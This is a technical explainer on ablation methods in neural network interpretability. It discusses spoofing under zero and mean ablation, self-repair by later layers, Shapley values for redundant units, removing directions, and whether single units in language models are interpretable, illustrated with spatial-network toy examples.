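Mean ablation fixes the place unit at its mean of 1/16. At position 11 every other unit is silent, so this faint activity is enough for the decoder to pick the right position. The binary unit is fixed at ½, a value it never normally takes, so the decoder adds 4 at every position when it should add 0 or 8, and its answer is always off by 4. Zeroing the binary unit instead makes the answer off by 8 half the time and correct the other half. The average error is the same under both methods, but accuracy is 50% with zeroing and 0% with mean ablation.

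*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement value can do harm. Deletion removes information the original value carried. Spoofing occurs when the new value causes errors in later stages, either because they treat the input as a different one or because they receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Almost all the harm from zeroing the steady unit comes from spoofing.

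Li and Janson reduce spoofing by searching for the constant that keeps the model's output closest to the intact model's, a method they call optimal ablation. Ablating with zero, the mean or a resampled value deletes the same information, so any additional harm must come from spoofing.

The comparison tested the methods on GPT-2 small, a language model, as it completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". Each ablation removed one attention head or one feed-forward block. The feed-forward blocks contain the model's ordinary units.

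| Replacement value | Harm from the optimal constant, as a share of the harm from this value (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11% | 0.59 |
| Resampled | 18% | 0.83 |
| Mean | 33% | 0.83 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.91 |

For a typical component, almost nine-tenths of the harm from zeroing was therefore due to spoofing. The last column compares each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement value from a sentence that differs only in its names. Zeroing exaggerated the harm and also ranked the components quite differently from counterfactual ablation.

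Counterfactual ablation is an imperfect standard because, as Li and Janson point out, its replacement values can still contain useful information about the original input. The optimal constant is defined as the one that does the least harm, so its low figures don't show that it measures importance correctly. Choosing it is a small step towards refitting, because the experimenter adjusts one value to suit the damaged network.

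These results may also overstate the problem for single units, especially place units. Place units are silent over most of the floor, so zeroing them can give later stages false information only inside the place field. This spoofing is a greater risk for band units and for heterogeneous units that are steadily active. A spatial version of counterfactual ablation would replace the unit's activity with its activity from a moment when the agent had the same heading and speed but was somewhere else. That would remove information about position while leaving the unit's response to movement mostly intact.

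The bias from zeroing depends on how the experimenter uses the result. If the targeted units are more active than the controls, zeroing exaggerates their importance and makes the code look selective. If the experimenter counts how many components a task needs, zeroing can make the code look more distributed. For example, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a reduced model needed more components to perform well when the rest were set to zero than when they were set to their means.

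### When the rest of the network compensates

Removing one part of a network can change what later parts do. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, a later layer compensated. The later layer responds differently because it receives different input. The model's weights don't change, so this compensation involves no learning, unlike the gradual recovery of rats with lesions.

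The compensation isn't exact. According to *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), it is usually partial, varies between inputs and sometimes overshoots.

Some compensation can come from ordinary rescaling. Suppose two components contribute signals of 3 and 4 in separate directions, and the network rescales its activity to a total length of 1. The original length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the signals become 0.6 and 0.8. If both support the same answer, their total is 1.4. Removing the first component would leave 0.8 without rescaling, but rescaling raises the remaining signal to 1. The total falls by 0.4 instead of 0.6, so rescaling offsets a third of the loss even though no unit has a backup role.

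Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in normal operation, each layer also tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had just added in five of the seven model families they studied. The cosine similarity between adjacent contributions, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions, averaged about −0.2.

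When the researchers removed one layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer added back some of the missing signal instead of cancelling signal as it normally does. This effect was strongest in the early layers. The researchers caution that removing a whole contribution puts the model in an unnatural state, and that the added signal may have a different cause from the normal cancelling.

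Compensation by later layers can distort the result of an ablation. Suppose one layer adds 10 to a signal and the next layer subtracts 2, leaving 8. If the experimenter removes the first layer's contribution and the next layer responds by adding 1, the signal falls by 7, to 1. If the experimenter instead holds the next layer at its original −2, the signal falls by 10, to −2. The difference of 3 is the next layer's compensation.

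An experimenter who measures only the final loss will therefore tend to underestimate what the removed part normally contributes, and may conclude that the code is distributed. Overcompensation can even make a useful component look harmful. Compensation could also distort the comparison with random removal if the network makes up for losing some types of unit better than others.

In a recurrent network, the remaining units could compensate for an ablation at later time steps by pulling the activity back towards its usual patterns. This might have reduced the harm in the experiments by Schøyen and colleagues and by Redman and colleagues. It is a poor explanation for the small effects that Nayebi and colleagues found, because they silenced a layer that fed the outputs directly, so almost nothing after it could compensate.

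Dropout biases the result in the same direction, because networks trained with it tend to keep spare copies of their signals. But McGrath and colleagues also found compensation in models trained without dropout. Patrawala and colleagues found no cancelling between adjacent layers in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, and suggest that the dropout in those models may be the reason.

Dropout also helps the experimenter, because a network trained with it has often received zeros from units that would otherwise be active, so a zero is less likely to act as a false signal. Banino and colleagues trained their agent with an incomplete goal code, which probably reduced spoofing when they silenced a quarter of the code.

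### Units that back each other up

Removing one unit at a time can miss an important signal altogether. Suppose an agent has three spatial units and reaches its goal in 20% of trials without any of them. Units A and B carry the same signal, which raises the success rate by 60 percentage points whether one or both are present. Unit C carries a different signal, which adds 20 points. The intact agent therefore succeeds in every trial, and it still does when only A or only B is removed.

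| Units removed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A | 100% |
| B | 100% |
| C | 80% |
| A and B | 40% |
| A, B and C | 20% |

Removing one unit at a time suggests that only unit C matters, although A and B together contribute three times as much. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* compares this to an orchestra, where the other string players can cover for one absent violinist, but the concert suffers badly if the whole string section is missing.

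The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is the average drop in performance caused by removing a unit, taken over every order in which the units could be removed one by one. In the example, removing A has no effect if B is still present and lowers performance by 60 points if B is already gone. Each case occurs in half the orders, so A's Shapley value is 30. B's is also 30 and C's is 20, and the three add up to the 80-point difference between the intact agent and one with no spatial units.

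Fakhar and Hilgetag used this method on their *Space Invaders* network, whose most influential unit had seemed dispensable when removed alone. They also found an interaction between two connections that single removals couldn't show. Cutting the unit's connection to itself badly damaged play, but cutting one of its input connections as well restored normal play, even though cutting that input connection alone did almost nothing. The input connection had a negative Shapley value, meaning that on average the network played better without it.

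As a check, they measured how much each single removal changed the correlations between units' activity. These changes had no relationship with the Shapley values, but the removals that caused the largest changes also tended to harm performance most. An experimenter might have mistaken this link with performance for confirmation that single removals had found the right units.

The main drawback is the number of tests required. A network of 19 units has 2¹⁹, or 524,288, possible combinations of present and absent units. A layer of 4,096 units, like those in the path-integration studies, has about 10¹²³³. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) notes that fully describing the effect of one of k paths through a network takes 2ᵏ⁻¹ tests, one for each combination of the other paths.

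Researchers therefore estimate Shapley values from a sample of removal orders. Fakhar and Hilgetag used 1,000 random orders, which takes about 19,000 removals for 19 units. The same number of orders would take about 4 million removals for 4,096 units, and might not be enough. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) reduces the computation with a multi-armed bandit algorithm, which uses the results so far to decide which measurements to make next.

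Removing larger parts of the network also reduces the computation needed. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, estimated Shapley values for the 256 experts in the language model Mixtral 8x7B. An expert is a block of units that the model uses for only some of its input. Removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic lowered accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 14%, and removing a single high-contributing expert lowered it by about as much.

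The same approach could work for spatial networks. If an experimenter sorted the units into six groups (grid, band, border, heading-tuned, place and heterogeneous), there would be only 64 combinations to test. Testing them all would show whether grid units become important once the band units are gone, which removing each group separately can't show. The groups would have to be equal in size, or the experimenter would need to compare them with random groups of matching sizes.

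Shapley values still don't identify the code, because two unrelated units that each add 30 points would have the same values as A and B. To tell these cases apart, Fakhar and Hilgetag calculate an interaction score, which is the joint contribution of two units minus what each contributes when the other is missing. The score is 60 − 60 − 60 = −60 for A and B, which shows that they overlap, and 60 − 30 − 30 = 0 for the unrelated units.

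The method also relies on measurements from badly damaged networks. When the experimenter removes units one by one in a random order, half of the measurements come from networks that have lost more than half their units. If zeroing units gives later stages misleading input, the problem will grow as more units are removed. In a language model that stops working after losing 10% of its parts, most of these measurements would show nothing.

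How a network was trained can matter as much as how the experimenter removes its units. Dixit and colleagues trained digit classifiers with 200 units in one layer, some with a penalty on large weights and some without. Removing the 40 units with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy to chance in the penalised networks, but only to 50% in the others. The penalty had made the networks rely on fewer units, the opposite of dropout's usual effect.

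This adds to the concern about the penalties Redman and colleagues used. A weaker penalty could have made their two-agent networks less sensitive to losing their top units, regardless of the task. Unlike an effect of the choice of replacement value, this would be a real difference between the networks.

### Removing a direction

A network's activity at any moment is a point in a space where each dimension is one unit's activity. The network may encode a variable along a direction in that space that involves many units. The experimenter can remove that direction by subtracting each activity pattern's component along it, which leaves activity along perpendicular directions unchanged.

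Suppose position and heading can each be 1 or −1, and activity can go above or below a baseline of zero. Unit A's activity is position plus heading, and unit B's is position minus heading. The network recovers position as (A + B)/2 and heading as (A − B)/2.

| Removed | Position output | Heading output |
|---|---|---|
| Unit A | Correct sign half the time, otherwise 0 | Correct sign half the time, otherwise 0 |
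| The position direction | Always 0 | Always correct |

Silencing unit A damages the coding of both position and heading because A helps to encode both. Removing the position direction sets A to the heading and B to its negative, so the network loses position completely but keeps heading. An experimenter should remove the direction to test whether the network uses position, and silence unit A to test whether the network depends on that unit.

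Removing a direction doesn't show whether the code is selective. If A encoded only position and B only heading, removing the position direction would be the same as silencing A, and the second row of the table would look exactly the same. The difference is in the direction itself. If wᵢ is the direction's weight on unit i, the effective number of units involved is

n = (Σ wᵢ²)² / Σ wᵢ⁴

This gives 1 when position depends on A alone and 2 when it depends equally on A and B. The experimenter can calculate it without removing anything, so the ablation only confirms that the network uses the direction. The number's accuracy also depends on the method for finding the direction, and a decoder's weights can differ from the network's own.

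Spatial variables often need more than one direction in activity space. Heading is circular, so it needs at least two, one for north–south and one for east–west. If only the north–south direction were removed, the network could still tell east from west. In code A, removing the single direction that best tracks distance along the corridor would still leave 16 different patterns of activity, so a later stage could in principle still recognise every position. If removing one direction does little harm, the variable may therefore occupy several.

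Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each feed-forward unit in a language model adds a fixed vector, scaled by the unit's activity, to the residual stream. Silencing the unit therefore removes only its own contribution along that vector's direction, and other units may still add to it. Removing the direction from the residual stream deletes every unit's contribution along it at once.

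### Are single units easier to interpret than researchers thought?

Many researchers had turned from units to directions because single units in language models seemed to respond to unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few units uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. If superposition were common, silencing a unit would disturb several unrelated variables, and researchers could learn little about any of them from the result.

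Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this view was mostly wrong. Cammarata treats a unit's positive and negative activity separately and estimates that, in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. An apparent mixture is often one concept that has grown. For example, one unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself". Cammarata warns that the exact percentage depends on how much weak activity is included and on how a single job is defined.

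Two other papers also support this view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that feed-forward units can describe a model's computations with as few parts as features extracted with sparse autoencoders. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what units contribute to the output as well as what activates them. It found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

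These findings make it more reasonable to ask what a single unit does, but a unit with a clear function is not necessarily part of a selective code. The binary unit for 8 signals the second half of the corridor, yet it belongs to a distributed code. Grid units are similar. Shone and Dunlap also found that changing a fact in a model usually meant changing many units, most of which represented something related to the fact. The fact was therefore distributed over units that were individually easy to interpret.

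In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used a form of ablation that bears more directly on whether codes are distributed or selective. On each forward pass through another Qwen model, they removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in its expert units, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The removed units changed with the input, so the test measures how few units the model needs at one time, not whether it can do without particular units altogether.

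In the 16-position corridor, this test would separate the two codes. Code A needs only one of its 16 units at each position (6%), while code B needs two of its four on average (50%). An experimenter could run the same test on a path-integrating network by keeping only the most active units at each step and counting how many the network needs. A small number would show that few units encode each position, but it would not rule out that the same units also help encode other positions.

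The number and percentage of units needed can also give different impressions. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. For each token, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its units, or about 14,000, and the largest needed 21.5%, or about 286,000. The larger model looks more selective by percentage, although it uses about twenty times as many units at once.

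It is unclear how far this applies to spatial networks. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects language models to pack extra features into the residual stream but not into their feed-forward units. The units in a path-integrating network carry the position estimate from one step to the next, like the residual stream, and also compute the update, like feed-forward units. Evidence about feed-forward units therefore doesn't settle whether single recurrent units are the right things to remove.

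It may not apply to Martorell's experiment on a language model either. Martorell recorded 4,096 units per layer in LLaMA-3.1-8B, which is the width of the model's residual stream. If those units were dimensions of the residual stream rather than feed-forward units, the model could easily have spread position over directions that didn't align with any single unit. Silencing the units most correlated with position would then have removed only part of the signal.
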